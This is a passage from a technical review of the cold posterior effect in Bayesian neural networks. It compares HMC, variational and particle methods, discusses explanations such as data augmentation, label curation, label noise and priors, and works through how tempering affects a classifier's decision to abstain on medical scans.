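Other researchers had been using cold posteriors for years before the effect had a name. Besides the two accidental cases described earlier, Wenzel and colleagues list two sampling papers, one by Leimkuhler and others that used temperatures below $10^{-3}$ and one by Heek and Kalchbrenner that used $T = 1/5$, and four papers on variational methods that reduced the weight of the KL term. Wenzel and colleagues knew of no published work in which a Bayesian deep network performed well at $T = 1$.

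I̶t is tempting to read this list as a string of independent discoveries.

The papers on the list cooled their posteriors for different reasons. Heek and Kalchbrenner counted each image five times to allow for the altered copies they trained on, and one of the variational papers reduced its KL weight for the same reason. Others tuned the amount of cooling until predictions improved. The list shows that cooling was common practice, but it is weaker evidence that each of those networks needed it.

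### The reply with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

The most direct challenge came from Izmailov and colleagues, whose very compute-intensive HMC runs served earlier as the reference for less demanding methods. They used the same two architectures as Wenzel and colleagues but made two changes to how the image network was trained.

First, they dropped data augmentation, which trains the network on randomly altered copies of each image. Wenzel and colleagues had flipped the photographs left to right and shifted them by a few pixels. Such copies make the likelihood hard to define, because they are neither new data nor exact repeats. Second, they replaced batch normalisation with filter response normalisation. Batch normalisation rescales signals inside the network using statistics from the current batch, so the prediction for one image depends on the other images in the batch, and the likelihood is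 no longer a simple product over examples. Filter response normalisation treats each image separately.

Under these conditions, HMC at $T = 1$ reached 89.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 88.5% for a deep ensemble of 50 networks, 86.5% for MFVI and 83.4% for one ordinary network. HMC also had the best accuracy and log-likelihood on IMDB and on CIFAR-100, a similar image set with 100 classes. Its ECE was similar to that of the other methods, except for the single network, which was the worst calibrated.

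These comparisons show that $T = 1$ can beat ordinary training, but not that it beats lower temperatures. To compare temperatures, Izmailov and colleagues ran HMC on IMDB at 0.03, 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10. Accuracy and log-likelihood were best at $T = 1$, but ECE was slightly better at colder temperatures. Because the tested values are about a factor of three apart, the best temperature could still lie between them, at 0.6 for example.

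They had no such series for HMC on CIFAR-10. Instead they ran the sampler and code of Wenzel and colleagues on it at two temperatures, with and without augmentation and with each kind of normalisation:

| Normalisation | Augmentation | Accuracy, $T = 1$ | Accuracy, $T = 0.1$ | Cross-entropy, $T = 1$ | Cross-entropy, $T = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | Yes | 87.5% | 91.1% | 0.376 | 0.282 |
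| Filter response | Yes | 85.5% | 89.6% | 0.434 | 0.317 |
| Batch | No | 86.9% | 85.2% | 0.401 | 0.479 |
| Filter response | No | 84.3% | 80.8% | 0.471 | 0.574 |

Cooling helped by about four percentage points with data augmentation and hurt without it. The kind of normalisation did not change whether cooling helped or hurt. Izmailov and colleagues concluded that the cold posterior effect is "largely an artifact of data augmentation".

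Wenzel and colleagues had run a similar experiment, which they called "slightly inconclusive". Without augmentation or batch normalisation, their ResNet had an accuracy of 87.8% at $T \approx 0.02$ and 87.1% at $T = 1$, with practically equal cross-entropies. Both teams agree that most of the benefit of tempering disappears, but disagree on whether a small gain in accuracy remains.

The table's best result, on both measures, is a cold posterior with augmentation. The ordinary network of Wenzel and colleagues, with augmentation and the full training set, reached 92.2%, which is higher than the 89.6% HMC reached without augmentation. Removing augmentation restores $T = 1$ as the best temperature partly by giving up something that improves image classifiers. Noci and colleagues say that, for this reason, simply turning augmentation off "is not really an option" for BNNs.

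Augmentation can't explain the original IMDB result, because Wenzel and colleagues didn't use any there. Izmailov and colleagues ran the published code on IMDB with its default settings and got 85.5% accuracy at $T = 1$, compared with the 81% they read from the original graph. They reproduced the effect on CIFAR-10 with the same code. The original finding therefore looks much less secure on IMDB than on CIFAR-10.

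### How far the HMC result can be trusted

To check whether HMC had run long enough, Izmailov and colleagues mainly used $\hat{R}$, which compares the variation within each run with the variation across runs started from different points. A value near 1 means that adding other runs contributes hardly any new variation. On IMDB, $\hat{R}$ was below 1.1 for 98% of the predicted probabilities, an even better result than on CIFAR-10, but it was again very large for some individual weights.

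The runs can agree well in their predictions and poorly in their weights because many different weight settings give the same predictions. For abstention, only the predictions matter. But the statistic can only compare regions that the runs have visited. If every run misses the same region, they will agree and still be wrong, and Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge that such a region could hold most of the posterior's probability.

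The temperature comparison rests on less evidence than the main results. It used a single run of 40 samples at each temperature, whereas the main IMDB result came from three runs and 1,200 samples. With only one run per temperature, there is no way to check how much the results vary between runs.

Cold posteriors are also harder to sample, because their peaks are steeper. Izmailov and colleagues had to use much smaller steps and higher-precision arithmetic at low temperatures. In the artificial-data test of Wenzel and colleagues, HMC diagnostics got much worse below $T = 0.05$ for networks with two or three layers. At worst, 2,500 samples carried about as much information as 189 independent ones. Poor sampling could therefore explain some of the coldest posteriors' disadvantage on IMDB. This possibility conflicts with the usual assumption that sampling error must make $T = 1$ look worse than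 it is.

### Augmentation, curated labels and small datasets

Noci and colleagues tested which conditions could each produce the effect on its own. They used the sampler of Wenzel and colleagues to train a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They tried six temperatures between $10^{-3}$ and 1, and measured the effect by dividing the cross-entropy at the best temperature by the cross-entropy at $T = 1$. A ratio of 1 means cooling brings no benefit, and lower values mean a stronger effect.

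On the full datasets without augmentation, $T = 1$ was at or close to the best temperature. With augmentation, the cold posterior effect appeared on both datasets. These results match the table above, and because the sampler needed less compute than HMC, they also show that the effect can disappear without HMC.

Noci and colleagues then looked at curation, the selection of examples with clear labels, which Aitchison had proposed could make a cold posterior appropriate. CIFAR-10 and SVHN are both curated, but neither showed the cold posterior effect without augmentation. To test stronger curation, they trained a network on part of the data and used copies of it as artificial labellers. Each copy drew a label at random from the network's predicted probabilities, and an image stayed in the dataset only if all the copies agreed. Curating the training set alone did not produce the effect, but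 curating the test set as well did.

That difference matters to anyone who picks a temperature on a clean test set. The networks were trained on curated images in both cases, and only the test images changed. A clinic that tests its system on scans with unanimous diagnoses could find that a cold posterior is best, and then use it on all its patients, including those whose diagnoses are doubtful. No one has run this experiment on medical images, but the mechanism doesn't depend on what the images show.

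The third condition was a small dataset. Noci and colleagues trained on random subsets of SVHN, from 4,096 to 32,768 images, and kept the number of training steps constant. They used no augmentation or artificial curation. The cold posterior effect still appeared, and it was stronger for smaller subsets. The same happened on a toy problem with two overlapping clouds of points, where the best possible boundary is a straight line. With 32 points, the boundary was simpler at $T = 0.01$ than at $T = 1$.

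So augmentation is enough to cause the effect, but the effect can also occur without it. The subset result is probably the most relevant for safety applications, where labelled examples are often scarce. Noci and colleagues interpret it as a sign of a bad prior, since the prior has more influence when there is less data.

The cold posterior effect can also occur without an inaccurate sampler. Noci and colleagues cite work by Adlam and others on Gaussian process regression, a Bayesian method whose posterior has an exact formula. Even there, cooling can improve predictions if the model assumes more noise than the data contain.

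### An agent that explores with its posterior

All the experiments so far scored predictions on a fixed test set. A system that acts on its uncertainty also affects which data it sees next. Cooling might harm such a system by making it so confident that it stops learning.

In deep Q-learning, a network estimates the future reward from each available action. *Priors Matter* (van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan, 2025) used a Bayesian version with ten parallel sampling runs. The agent picks one network from the posterior, acts for a while as though its estimates were correct, and then picks another. When the networks' estimates differ, the agent tries different actions, so the spread of the posterior controls how much it explores.

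The experiments used temperatures of 0, 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 and 1 on four simplified Atari games, with 50 repetitions each, and on Deep Sea, a task designed to be difficult without systematic exploration. Colder posteriors solved Deep Sea more often and earned more reward in the games, even in Breakout, where the agent's settings had been tuned at $T = 1$. None of the experiments used data augmentation.

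At $T = 0$, each of the ten runs becomes ordinary training with a penalty on large weights, but the runs still start from different points and can end up at different networks. The agent therefore keeps the variety of a deep ensemble and loses only the spread around each network. The experiment shows that this variety worked better for exploration than the samples at $T = 1$.

Changing the prior narrowed the gap, and a prior fitted to the weights of agents trained on other tasks almost closed it in three of the games. When van der Vaart and colleagues also fitted the likelihood to each game, $T = 1$ beat $T = 0$ in every game where the agent learned anything. But every agent did much worse than with the fitted prior alone, so a setting in which $T = 1$ wins may not be worth using.

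Reward is also an indirect measure of how good an agent's uncertainty estimates are. An agent can score well because its value estimates are good, even if its uncertainty doesn't indicate when they are wrong. The experiment therefore gives no reason to think that an agent with a cold posterior would stop and ask for help when it should.

### Seven approximations compared

Most people who use BNNs lack the compute for HMC or long stochastic-gradient runs. The 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues is the broadest test of the methods these users are likely to choose instead. It covers seven methods and four families of prior on three image datasets: CIFAR-10, MNIST (handwritten digits) and FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing). Temperatures ranged from 1 down to $10^{-7}$, with three repetitions for each combination and no data augmentation.

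Two of the methods were forms of MFVI, and one was a Laplace approximation. The other four were particle methods, which resemble deep ensembles. They train several networks together, pull each towards settings with high posterior probability, and push the networks apart so they don't all become the same. Parameter-space versions do this by pushing the weights apart. Two networks with very different weights may still make the same predictions, so function-space versions push the predictions apart instead.

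The strength of the effect depended heavily on the method:

| Method | Benefit from cooling | Performance overall |
|---|---|---|
| MFVI (two versions) | Strong | Weakest, even at the best temperature |
| Laplace approximation | Mixed | Good log-likelihood, poor ECE |
| Parameter-space particles | Weak | Often as good as ordinary training or better |
| Function-space particles | Slight but visible | Often as good as ordinary training or better |

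The entry for Laplace reflects some inconsistency in the paper, which calls the effect "pronounced" in the results and "mixed" in the conclusion. Cooling should matter for this method because it shrinks the Gaussian without moving its centre. At a very low temperature, the method therefore just returns the ordinary network's predictions. If that improves the score, the Gaussian was too wide to be useful.

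The choice between Gaussian, Laplace, Cauchy and Student-t priors made little difference in any of these experiments. This seems to conflict with earlier work by Fortuin and others, who found that priors with heavier tails could reduce the cold posterior effect. But they used stochastic-gradient sampling, and their additional tests with MFVI also showed little sensitivity to the prior. A crude approximation like MFVI may blur the differences between priors. Cheng and colleagues also kept the scale of each prior fixed, so they tested only the effect of its shape.

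Cheng and colleagues advise choosing the inference method first and then tuning the temperature, before spending effort on simple priors. This is sensible for someone who wants accurate predictions, but it's less clear that it helps someone decide when to abstain. They chose the training settings by validation accuracy, and they note that this may have favoured classification over good uncertainty estimates. They attribute a spike in the Laplace method's log-likelihood loss to this choice. They didn't test shifted data or abstention, so a temperature that looks harmless in their graphs could still change which cases a system sends to an expert.

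### Where the effect appears and where it does not

The results fit together better once the sampler and the training conditions are listed beside them:

| Task | Method | Conditions | Does cooling help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and SVHN | Stochastic-gradient sampling | Augmentation | Yes, clearly |
| CIFAR-10 and SVHN | Stochastic-gradient sampling | Full data, no augmentation | No, or very little |
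| SVHN subsets | Stochastic-gradient sampling | No augmentation | Yes, more so with fewer images |
| IMDB | Stochastic-gradient sampling | No augmentation | Disputed |
| IMDB | HMC | No augmentation | No, except slightly for ECE |
| Artificial data drawn from the prior | HMC and stochastic-gradient sampling | Correct model | No |
| Three image datasets | MFVI | No augmentation | Yes, strongly |
| Three image datasets | Parameter-space particles | No augmentation | Little |
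| Simplified Atari games and Deep Sea | Stochastic-gradient sampling | Gaussian prior and likelihood | Yes |

Bayesian networks do not always need cooling, and augmentation is not the only cause of the cold posterior effect, given the results on the SVHN subsets and the games. The rows where $T = 1$ performs best have plenty of data or a correct model, a fairly accurate sampler and no augmentation. A hospital that trains MFVI on a few thousand augmented scans has none of these advantages, and would probably get its best test scores from a cold posterior. Those scores would come from familiar images, though, and even accurate HMC at $T = 1$ does surprisingly badly on corrupted ones.

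## Why cooling helps, and whether a tempered posterior still expresses belief

The first premise of the argument for abstention is that one may act on a tempered predictive distribution. Below $T = 1$, the stated prior and likelihood no longer justify that distribution's confidence, so one needs other assumptions that imply the cooled distribution. Explanations of why cooling helps differ on what those assumptions are, and so on what a confidence of 0.95 means after cooling.

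### Labels that several people had to agree on

Aitchison starts from how people assemble image datasets. The students who labelled CIFAR-10 were told that wrongly including an image was worse than wrongly leaving one out, and the dataset's creator then checked every label. ImageNet's makers accepted an image only after several online workers agreed on its class. The images that remain are clearer than images in general, but the usual likelihood treats each label as one person's opinion of a random image.

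Suppose instead that $S$ people label every image independently, and that an image enters the dataset only if they all choose the same class. Write $p_y(x,w)$ for the probability, according to a network with weights $w$, that one labeller chooses class $y$ for image $x$. The probability that all of them choose $y$ is a product of $S$ equal terms:

$$P(\text{all choose } y\mid x,w) = \prod_{s=1}^{S} p_y(x,w) = p_y(x,w)^S$$

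This is the ordinary likelihood raised to the power $S$, which is a tempered likelihood with $T = 1/S$. With three labellers, $T$ is 1/3. The extra weight does not overcount the data in this case, because three people each gave that label.

One might object that we already know the labellers agreed, since the image is in the dataset, and that the likelihood should therefore be the probability of $y$ given agreement. But agreement is itself evidence about the weights. The expression above splits into two factors:

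$$p_y^S = \frac{p_y^S}{\sum_k p_k^S} \times \sum_k p_k^S$$

The first factor is the probability of class $y$ given that the labellers agreed, and the second is the probability that they agreed. The second factor is large only if the network is nearly certain of some class, so every image in the dataset favours networks that are certain about it.

By the same reasoning, each rejected image contributes a factor of $1 - \sum_k p_k^S$ to the likelihood, which is larger for networks that are unsure about the image. Dataset makers usually discard these images, and the standard cold posterior omits their factors. The model therefore justifies the power on the likelihood but not the omission of these factors.

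Aitchison tested the effect of this omission on artificial data from a Gaussian process. When the likelihood included the rejected inputs, $T = 1$ was best. When both training and testing left them out, as in ordinary benchmarks, the best temperature fell roughly in line with $1/S$. A third version, with four labellers, left the rejected inputs out of training but counted them in the test score, and the best temperature returned to about 1. In this toy problem, cooling helped only if the test also excluded the ambiguous inputs. Similarly, Noci and colleagues used artificial labellers and produced the effect only after curating the test set.

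The best real-world evidence comes from Galaxy Zoo 2, in which about 50 volunteers classified each galaxy image. Aitchison compared 12,500 galaxies chosen at random with the 12,500 on which the volunteers agreed most. As the temperature fell, the test error and log-likelihood changed by a factor of about three on the high-agreement galaxies but by only about 20% on the random ones. The smaller effect may have another cause, because Aitchison also trained on rotated copies of the images.

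A second experiment used CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 human labels for each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. Cooling greatly helped a network trained on one label per image, but it helped a network trained on all 50 much less. Aitchison concedes that the experiment's design partly explains this difference, because 50 labels make the likelihood 50 times as strong. Still, 50 real labels differ from 50 copies of one label when an image is ambiguous. If 30 people say "cat" and 20 say "dog", the likelihood is highest for a network that gives "cat" a probability of 0.6, whereas counting a single "cat" label 50 times makes the likelihood highest at a probability of 1.

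Curation can't be the whole explanation, since the effect almost disappeared on full curated datasets without augmentation. Noci and colleagues also note that real datasets often allow some disagreement among labellers. The temperatures also imply an implausible number of labellers. Wenzel and colleagues still got good results at $T = 10^{-4}$, which would correspond to 10,000 unanimous labellers. Aitchison never expected the match to be exact, and thinks the effective number for CIFAR-10 could exceed ten, but that is still far from 10,000. Cold posteriors also helped the game-playing agents of van der Vaart and colleagues, whose data no human had labelled.

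### A likelihood that expects too much label noise

Curation is one way data can have less noise than the model assumes. Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020) make the more general case in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty* by asking how likely we should think it is that a second person would label an image differently from the first. For a handwritten 7, this is very unlikely. In a two-class Gaussian process model whose prior already favoured confident predictions, the probability of a different second label was 2% at $T = 1$ and about 0.4% at $T = 0.01$.

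Adlam and colleagues then isolated the effect of noise in a regression problem with 100 points, where the true noise had a standard deviation of 0.1. When the model assumed the correct value, $T = 1$ gave the best log-likelihood. When it overstated the noise as 1, a temperature below 1 was best, and when it understated the noise as 0.01, a temperature above 1 was best. The prior was the one that had generated the data and the posterior was exact, so neither a bad prior nor a bad sampler could have caused the result. Cooling narrowed the forecast, including its allowance for noise, without changing the mean prediction. Their version of cooling therefore corrects an overstated noise level more directly than the version in the earlier drug example, where the forecast kept its full noise variance.

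The third case matters in practice because someone who cools a posterior out of habit moves the temperature in the wrong direction when the labels are noisier than the model assumes.

Ordinary classifiers lack the noise setting that regression models have. Kapoor and colleagues describe two people with identical training data, one who knows that some labels are wrong and one who knows that all are right. The two should prefer different decision boundaries, but a standard BNN gives them the same one.

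To find the noise level that this standard BNN assumes, Kapoor and colleagues consider a single image and ignore the prior over weights. Suppose every list of probabilities for the $C$ classes is equally plausible at first. After one label, the plausibility of each list follows a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities, and the average probability of the labelled class is $2/(C+1)$. For 100 classes this is about 2%, on an image whose label the model has just seen. Raising the likelihood to the power $1/T$ changes the average to

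$$\frac{1 + 1/T}{C + 1/T}$$

For ten classes, the confidence is 18% at $T = 1$, 55% at $T = 0.1$ and 92% at $T = 0.01$. A real network's confidence may be higher or lower, because its prior correlates its predictions for different images. But the calculation shows why one label can be weak evidence under a standard likelihood, and why the sensible temperature may be far below 1.

Kapoor and colleagues' alternative is a "noisy Dirichlet" likelihood, built from a distribution that favours probabilities near 0 or 1. A noise parameter sets the strength of this preference, and lower noise means more confidence in the observed labels. On image classification, this model at $T = 1$ performed as well as or better than the tempered posterior, even with data augmentation. This is good evidence for the noise explanation, because cooling no longer helped once the model included the belief that the labels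 were clean.

The belief that the labels contain little noise was also correct. Kapoor and colleagues worked almost entirely with image datasets that have practically no label noise, and they offer no guarantee for noisy labels. A clinic whose specialists disagree about one scan in ten would need a different noise setting. Even then, a single setting for the whole dataset would not distinguish the scans specialists agree on from those they don't.

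### Altered copies of the training images

Data augmentation was the condition that most reliably produced the cold posterior effect. Kapoor and colleagues attribute this to the way augmentation divides up the evidence. Suppose training uses $K$ altered copies of each image. The sampler sees a random copy at each step, so over many steps it follows the average of their log-likelihoods. Each image then contributes

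$$\prod_{k=1}^{K} p(y\mid x_k,w)^{1/K}$$

where $x_k$ is the $k$th copy. Each copy therefore counts as only $1/K$ of a labelled image. If the network gave all the copies the same prediction, the fractions would add up to one full label and nothing would be lost. But if it treated them as unrelated images, each would get very little evidence. With ten classes and eight copies, the average probability from the calculation above falls from 18% to 11%.

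Cooling to $T = 1/K$ restores every copy to the weight of a full labelled example. That is too much weight, because a photograph shifted by two pixels contains almost no new information. The right temperature must therefore lie between $1/K$ and 1. *The Fine Print on Tempered Posteriors* (Pitas and Arbel, 2023) summarises work by Bachmann and others (2022) that interprets the temperature as a way to match the nominal number of training examples to the effective number.

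In a small test of the mechanism, Kapoor and colleagues trained a network on 50 points from a spiral pattern and added copies flipped across the axes. The network fitted the training points worse with the copies than without them. They used HMC, so a crude sampler did not cause the worse fit. Cooling to $T = 0.1$ gave a nearly perfect fit, and so did the noisy Dirichlet likelihood without cooling.

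Nabarro and others (2022) used a likelihood that averages the network's output probabilities over all the augmented copies of an image before comparing them with the label. This makes it a valid probability of the label, but cooling still helped. Kapoor and colleagues reply that a valid likelihood can still describe the data badly, since nobody labels a photograph by considering every possible shift and flip of it. The reply is fair, but it changes the explanation. The fault must be that the likelihood, proper or not, assumes too much noise, not simply that augmentation makes it improper.

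Splitting the evidence among altered copies of the images may not be enough to make cooling useful. In *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Zhang (2024) scrambled the pixels instead of making the usual alterations, and cooling raised the average test loss of the networks in the posterior. Zhang concludes that cooling helps when the altered copies carry real information about the task, because a colder posterior fits them more closely.

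### Priors that favour the wrong networks

Wenzel and colleagues suspected that cooling helps because the prior is poor, partly because a network drawn at random from their Gaussian prior tends to put nearly every image in the same class. Wilson and Izmailov reproduced this behaviour and attributed it to the prior's scale. Individual networks gave more varied predictions when the standard deviation was smaller, such as 0.24. Even under the wide prior, the average prediction over many networks was reasonable, and a modest amount of data corrected the individual networks. But Wenzel and colleagues had found that cooling helped at every prior variance they tried, so the prior's scale alone doesn't explain the benefit.

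Cheng and colleagues found that the shape of the prior made little difference. The heavier-tailed priors of Fortuin and others (2022) weakened the effect in fully connected networks but, as Zhang notes, did not remove it in convolutional networks, the usual kind for images. Kapoor and colleagues add that the effect in the fully connected networks was tiny to begin with, about a quarter of a percentage point of accuracy on FashionMNIST.

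The better evidence for bad priors is that fitted priors nearly removed the benefit of cooling in some of the games. The prior and the noise level are not wholly separate causes, though, because a prior over weights is also a prior over how confident a network's outputs are. Aitchison added random errors to the CIFAR-10 labels, found that the benefit of cooling shrank and eventually reversed, and argued that the prior was therefore probably not at fault. But a bad prior could also explain this result, because a prior that favours low-confidence outputs would become more suitable as the labels got noisier.

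### Underfitting, and the model that a tempered posterior belongs to

Zhang looks for what these explanations have in common, and proposes that cooling helps only when the Bayesian posterior underfits. The argument concerns tempered likelihoods. Write $\lambda = 1/T$. The average training loss of the networks in the posterior then changes with $\lambda$ as follows:

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(\mathcal{D}\mid w)\big] = -\mathrm{Var}\big[\log p(\mathcal{D}\mid w)\big] \leq 0$$

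Both the expectation and the variance are over the tempered posterior. Lowering the temperature improves the average fit to the data unless all the networks fit it equally well. If it also improves predictions on new data, then the Bayesian posterior underfits in Zhang's sense, because some colder posterior fits the training data better and also predicts new data better.

In experiments on handwritten digits, a network with a very narrow prior (standard deviation 0.0005) fit the data badly and benefited strongly from cooling. Using a prior with standard deviation 1 greatly reduced the benefit, as did using a larger network. Wenzel and colleagues had found the opposite trend with size, with the best temperature falling as networks grew. Zhang attributes this to their cooling the prior as well as the likelihood. The result about training loss need not hold when the prior is also cooled.

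The theorem is correct but limited as an explanation. Tempering the likelihood always improves the training fit, so any case in which it also helps on new data counts as underfitting by definition. That doesn't show whether the cause was clean labels, augmentation or a narrow prior, or which patients the Bayesian posterior was too unsure about.

Zhang's second result is that any tempered posterior is also the ordinary Bayesian posterior of a different model, with a different likelihood and prior. For classification, the proof splits the tempered likelihood into two factors, as Aitchison's derivation does, with $1/T$ in place of $S$. The first factor becomes the new likelihood, in which every prediction is sharper. The second factor, $\sum_k p_k^{1/T}$ for each training image, multiplies the prior. With two classes and $T = 1/3$, it is 0.25 for a network that gives 0.5 to each class and 0.97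 for one that gives 0.99 to either class. So the new prior gives more weight to networks that are confident about the training images, whether or not they are right.

Kapoor and colleagues tested the first factor on its own, as a likelihood with rescaled logits. On CIFAR-10 it never did better than the tempered likelihood, and cooling still helped. Much of the benefit of tempering must therefore come from the second factor, the preference for confident networks. Aitchison reads that factor as evidence that labellers agreed, while Zhang reads it as a prior opinion. Both readings give the same numbers, but only Aitchison's could be checked against records of how the dataset was made.

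This makes the tempered posterior formally Bayesian, but the equivalent model is an odd thing to believe. Its prior depends on which images are in the training set, an idea for which Zhang cites *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?*, among others. The prior favors networks that are certain about the scans of patients in the training set, but has no such factor for new patients. The predictions don't match the model either, because practitioners average the original, unsharpened probabilities, whereas someone who believed the model would use its sharper likelihood for new patients too.

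Aitchison's model at least gives a reason for the mismatch. The sharper formula is right for a curated test image because it predicts the label that several people agreed on. The original probabilities are right for an image "from the wild" with a single labeller. A clinic that sees every patient should therefore use the original probabilities, but its posterior should also account for the images that curation removed.

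### Honest belief or a symptom of an error

Wilson and Izmailov defend tempering by arguing that every model is misspecified, meaning that some of its assumptions are false, and that a person who knows this shouldn't reason as though the model were true. They think a tempered posterior can express that person's beliefs better than the untempered one, and that it would be very surprising if $T = 1$ were the best value. They also answer the complaint that cooling counts the data more than once, arguing that Bayesians already accept a similar practice, empirical Bayes, which sets the prior using the same data that then updates it.

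This is a good argument against insisting on $T = 1$, but it doesn't favour cooling over warming. Someone who only knows that a model is wrong somewhere would usually want to be less sure of its conclusions, which calls for warming. Cooling requires a more specific belief, such as that the labels are less noisy than the likelihood implies. Wilson and Izmailov also endorse choosing $T$ by cross-validation, which finds the temperature that scores best on held-out data. That temperature may not correspond to anything the user believes.

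They also give a computational reason to cool. Suppose we estimate the mean of a Gaussian over ten million weights, centred on zero, from ten random draws. Each weight's average is only slightly off, but the errors add up across all the weights, and the estimate lands about 1,000 units from zero. Ten draws from a colder distribution would give a closer estimate. Cooling here compensates for having too few samples, and the narrower spread of the cold samples doesn't represent anyone's uncertainty about the weights.

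Wenzel and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same facts. They argue that if the best predictions require departing from Bayes' rule, then something in the prior, the likelihood or the inference is wrong, and researchers should find it. Aitchison offers a justification for tempering but mostly agrees with them, saying that a need for very strong tempering may point to a problem with inference or the prior, and that fixing the problem is essential for accurate uncertainty.

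The two camps agree that the untempered model is wrong but disagree about whether a well-chosen temperature is an adequate fix. It often is for test accuracy, but there is a stronger case for looking for another fix when the model is used for abstention, because fixes with the same average score can give different confidence on a particular scan. The noisy Dirichlet likelihood and the fitted priors for games also show that this search can succeed.

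Pitas and Arbel reject an assumption that both sides share, that the right model would make the temperature unnecessary. They argue from PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"), which limit the loss on new data. Take any distribution $q$ over the weights, and average the loss over the networks in it. In one such bound, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of $n$ training examples,

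$$\text{test loss} \leq \text{training loss} + \frac{T}{n}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(w)\big) + \ln\frac{1}{\delta} + \Psi(T)\Big]$$

The term $\Psi(T)$ accounts for how far training losses can differ from true losses. It doesn't depend on $q$, so the posterior with its likelihood tempered at temperature $T$ minimises the right-hand side. At $T = 1$ this is the Bayesian posterior. Lowering $T$ reduces the penalty for moving away from the prior but increases $\Psi$, so the best $T$ need not be 1. On this account, people need a temperature because they judge Bayesian models by their performance on new data, which Bayes' rule isn't guaranteed to optimise.

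Their second argument is that a temperature does more than correct the noise level or the prior. In a simplified linear model, their bound depends on $T$ together with several other quantities, including the curvature of the loss around the trained network. To test this, they trained ten networks with similar errors on each of four image datasets and put a Laplace approximation around each network. At some temperatures, the test error varied widely between the ten, even with the same data, prior and temperature. They reason that the ten should have behaved alike if temperature only corrected the assumed noise.

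That experiment concerns the approximation more than Bayes' rule, because an exact posterior includes all ten networks and doesn't depend on which one a training run found. Pitas and Arbel acknowledge that they tested only the Laplace approximation and that PAC-Bayes bounds are often loose. Their results don't contradict Zhang, whose equivalent model exists at every temperature but involves more than a new noise level. They do show that a practical temperature may be correcting several things at once, which makes it hard to infer any one belief from its value.

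In the same experiments, the coldest temperatures almost always gave the best accuracy. A clinic that tuned $T$ for accuracy could therefore end up with a single network, and would then have no disagreement between networks to use in deciding when to abstain.

### A scan that the labellers would have disputed

The curation account makes the clearest prediction about abstention, and an invented example can test it. Three specialists label every scan, and the clinic trains only on scans where all three agree. For one kind of faint lesion, each specialist independently has a 60% chance of saying "disease". All three agree on such a scan only $0.6^3 + 0.4^3 = 28\%$ of the time, so curation removes most of these scans. Suppose the training set has 100 clear scans and none with a faint lesion.

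Two networks have equal prior probability. The less confident one gives 0.98 to the correct class on clear scans and 0.60 to disease on faint lesions, which matches the specialists. The more confident one gives 0.99 and 0.95 respectively. On the 100 clear scans, the likelihood favours the more confident network by $(0.99/0.98)^{100}$, or about 2.8 to 1. Tempering at $T = 1/3$ cubes this ratio to 21 to 1.

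The cautious network gives a 72% probability to the specialists disagreeing about a faint lesion, and the bold network gives 14%. If we include the rejected scans, each one therefore favours the cautious network by about 5 to 1.

| Evidence in the posterior | Odds, bold to cautious | Confidence on a new faint lesion |
|---|---|---|
| 100 kept scans, $T = 1$ | 2.8 to 1 | 0.86 |
| 100 kept scans, $T = 1/3$ | 21 to 1 | 0.93 |
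| 100 kept and 2 rejected scans, power of 3 for agreement | 0.8 to 1 | 0.76 |
| 100 kept and 10 rejected scans, power of 3 for agreement | 1 to about 500,000 | 0.60 |

If the system answers only when its confidence is above 0.9, then with the tempered posterior it diagnoses the new patient by itself, with 0.93 confidence in an answer that a randomly chosen specialist would share 60% of the time. With the untempered posterior, it is also overconfident but abstains. The tempering power was correct for three unanimous labellers. The error arose because the data excluded the scans on which the labellers split, and including two of those would have been enough to change the decision.

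The same temperature does no harm on the clear scans, so a test set of clear scans would not reveal the problem. If cooling encodes the fact that people agreed about the training images, the resulting confidence is justified only for new images on which they would also agree, and a new patient's scan may not be one of them.

The other explanations for why cooling helps imply different risks. If the likelihood overstated label noise in general, cooling is reasonable wherever labels are as clean as in training, and the faint lesion is again an exception. If augmentation diluted the evidence, some cooling only restores what was lost, so confidence on familiar kinds of scan may be sound. But a clinic can't tell from the best temperature how much of the cooling restores lost evidence and how much overstates the evidence.

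A bad prior is more worrying because it has the most influence where the training data provide little information, including on unusual scans, and cooling the whole posterior strengthens the effect of the prior as well as that of the data. The PAC-Bayes account does not justify confidence on any particular scan, because the bound limits the average loss over cases from the same population as the training data.

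Keeping the disputed scans and every specialist's label is a direct remedy for the curation problem. A network trained on the individual votes would learn that specialists split 60 to 40 on faint lesions, without anyone having to choose a temperature to represent agreement. If the votes are lost, the clinic can at least collect some disputed scans and include them when it tunes $T$.

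## Whether tempering makes confidence match accuracy

A clinic that can't justify its temperature as a belief could still defend it by its results. If predictions with a confidence of 0.95 are right 95% of the time on the clinic's ordinary patients, it may not matter much where the 0.95 came from. This is premise 2 of the argument for abstention, and it concerns only data like the training data. Wenzel and colleagues found some support for it, since cooling lowered ECE on both of their tasks, but later measurements are less encouraging.

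### Better calibration at the cost of accuracy

Pitas and Arbel, whose Laplace approximation experiments were discussed earlier, also looked for a temperature that would improve calibration without hurting accuracy. They used a WideResNet22 for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN and a smaller convolutional network for FashionMNIST, and averaged the predictions of 100 networks drawn from the approximation at each temperature. The coldest approximation is just the trained network, so any difference from its results is due to the spread of the sampled networks around it.

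Test error fell quickly as the temperature dropped and then levelled off, and the coldest posterior was almost always the most accurate. Keeping some spread in the posterior lowered expected calibration error (ECE), but on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, better calibration came with lower accuracy. Only FashionMNIST did not show this trade-off. Repeating the experiment with data augmentation on the two CIFAR datasets gave similar results.

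The likely reason is that noise in the weights makes the networks disagree, which lowers their average confidence. This reduces overconfidence, but the noise also makes predictions less accurate. Suppose a single network is right on 92% of scans with an average confidence of 97%, and the average of the noisy networks is right on 89% with an average confidence of 90%. The gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from five points to one, but the system makes three more mistakes per hundred scans. This helps abstention only if the extra mistakes have low confidence, which ECE doesn't measure.

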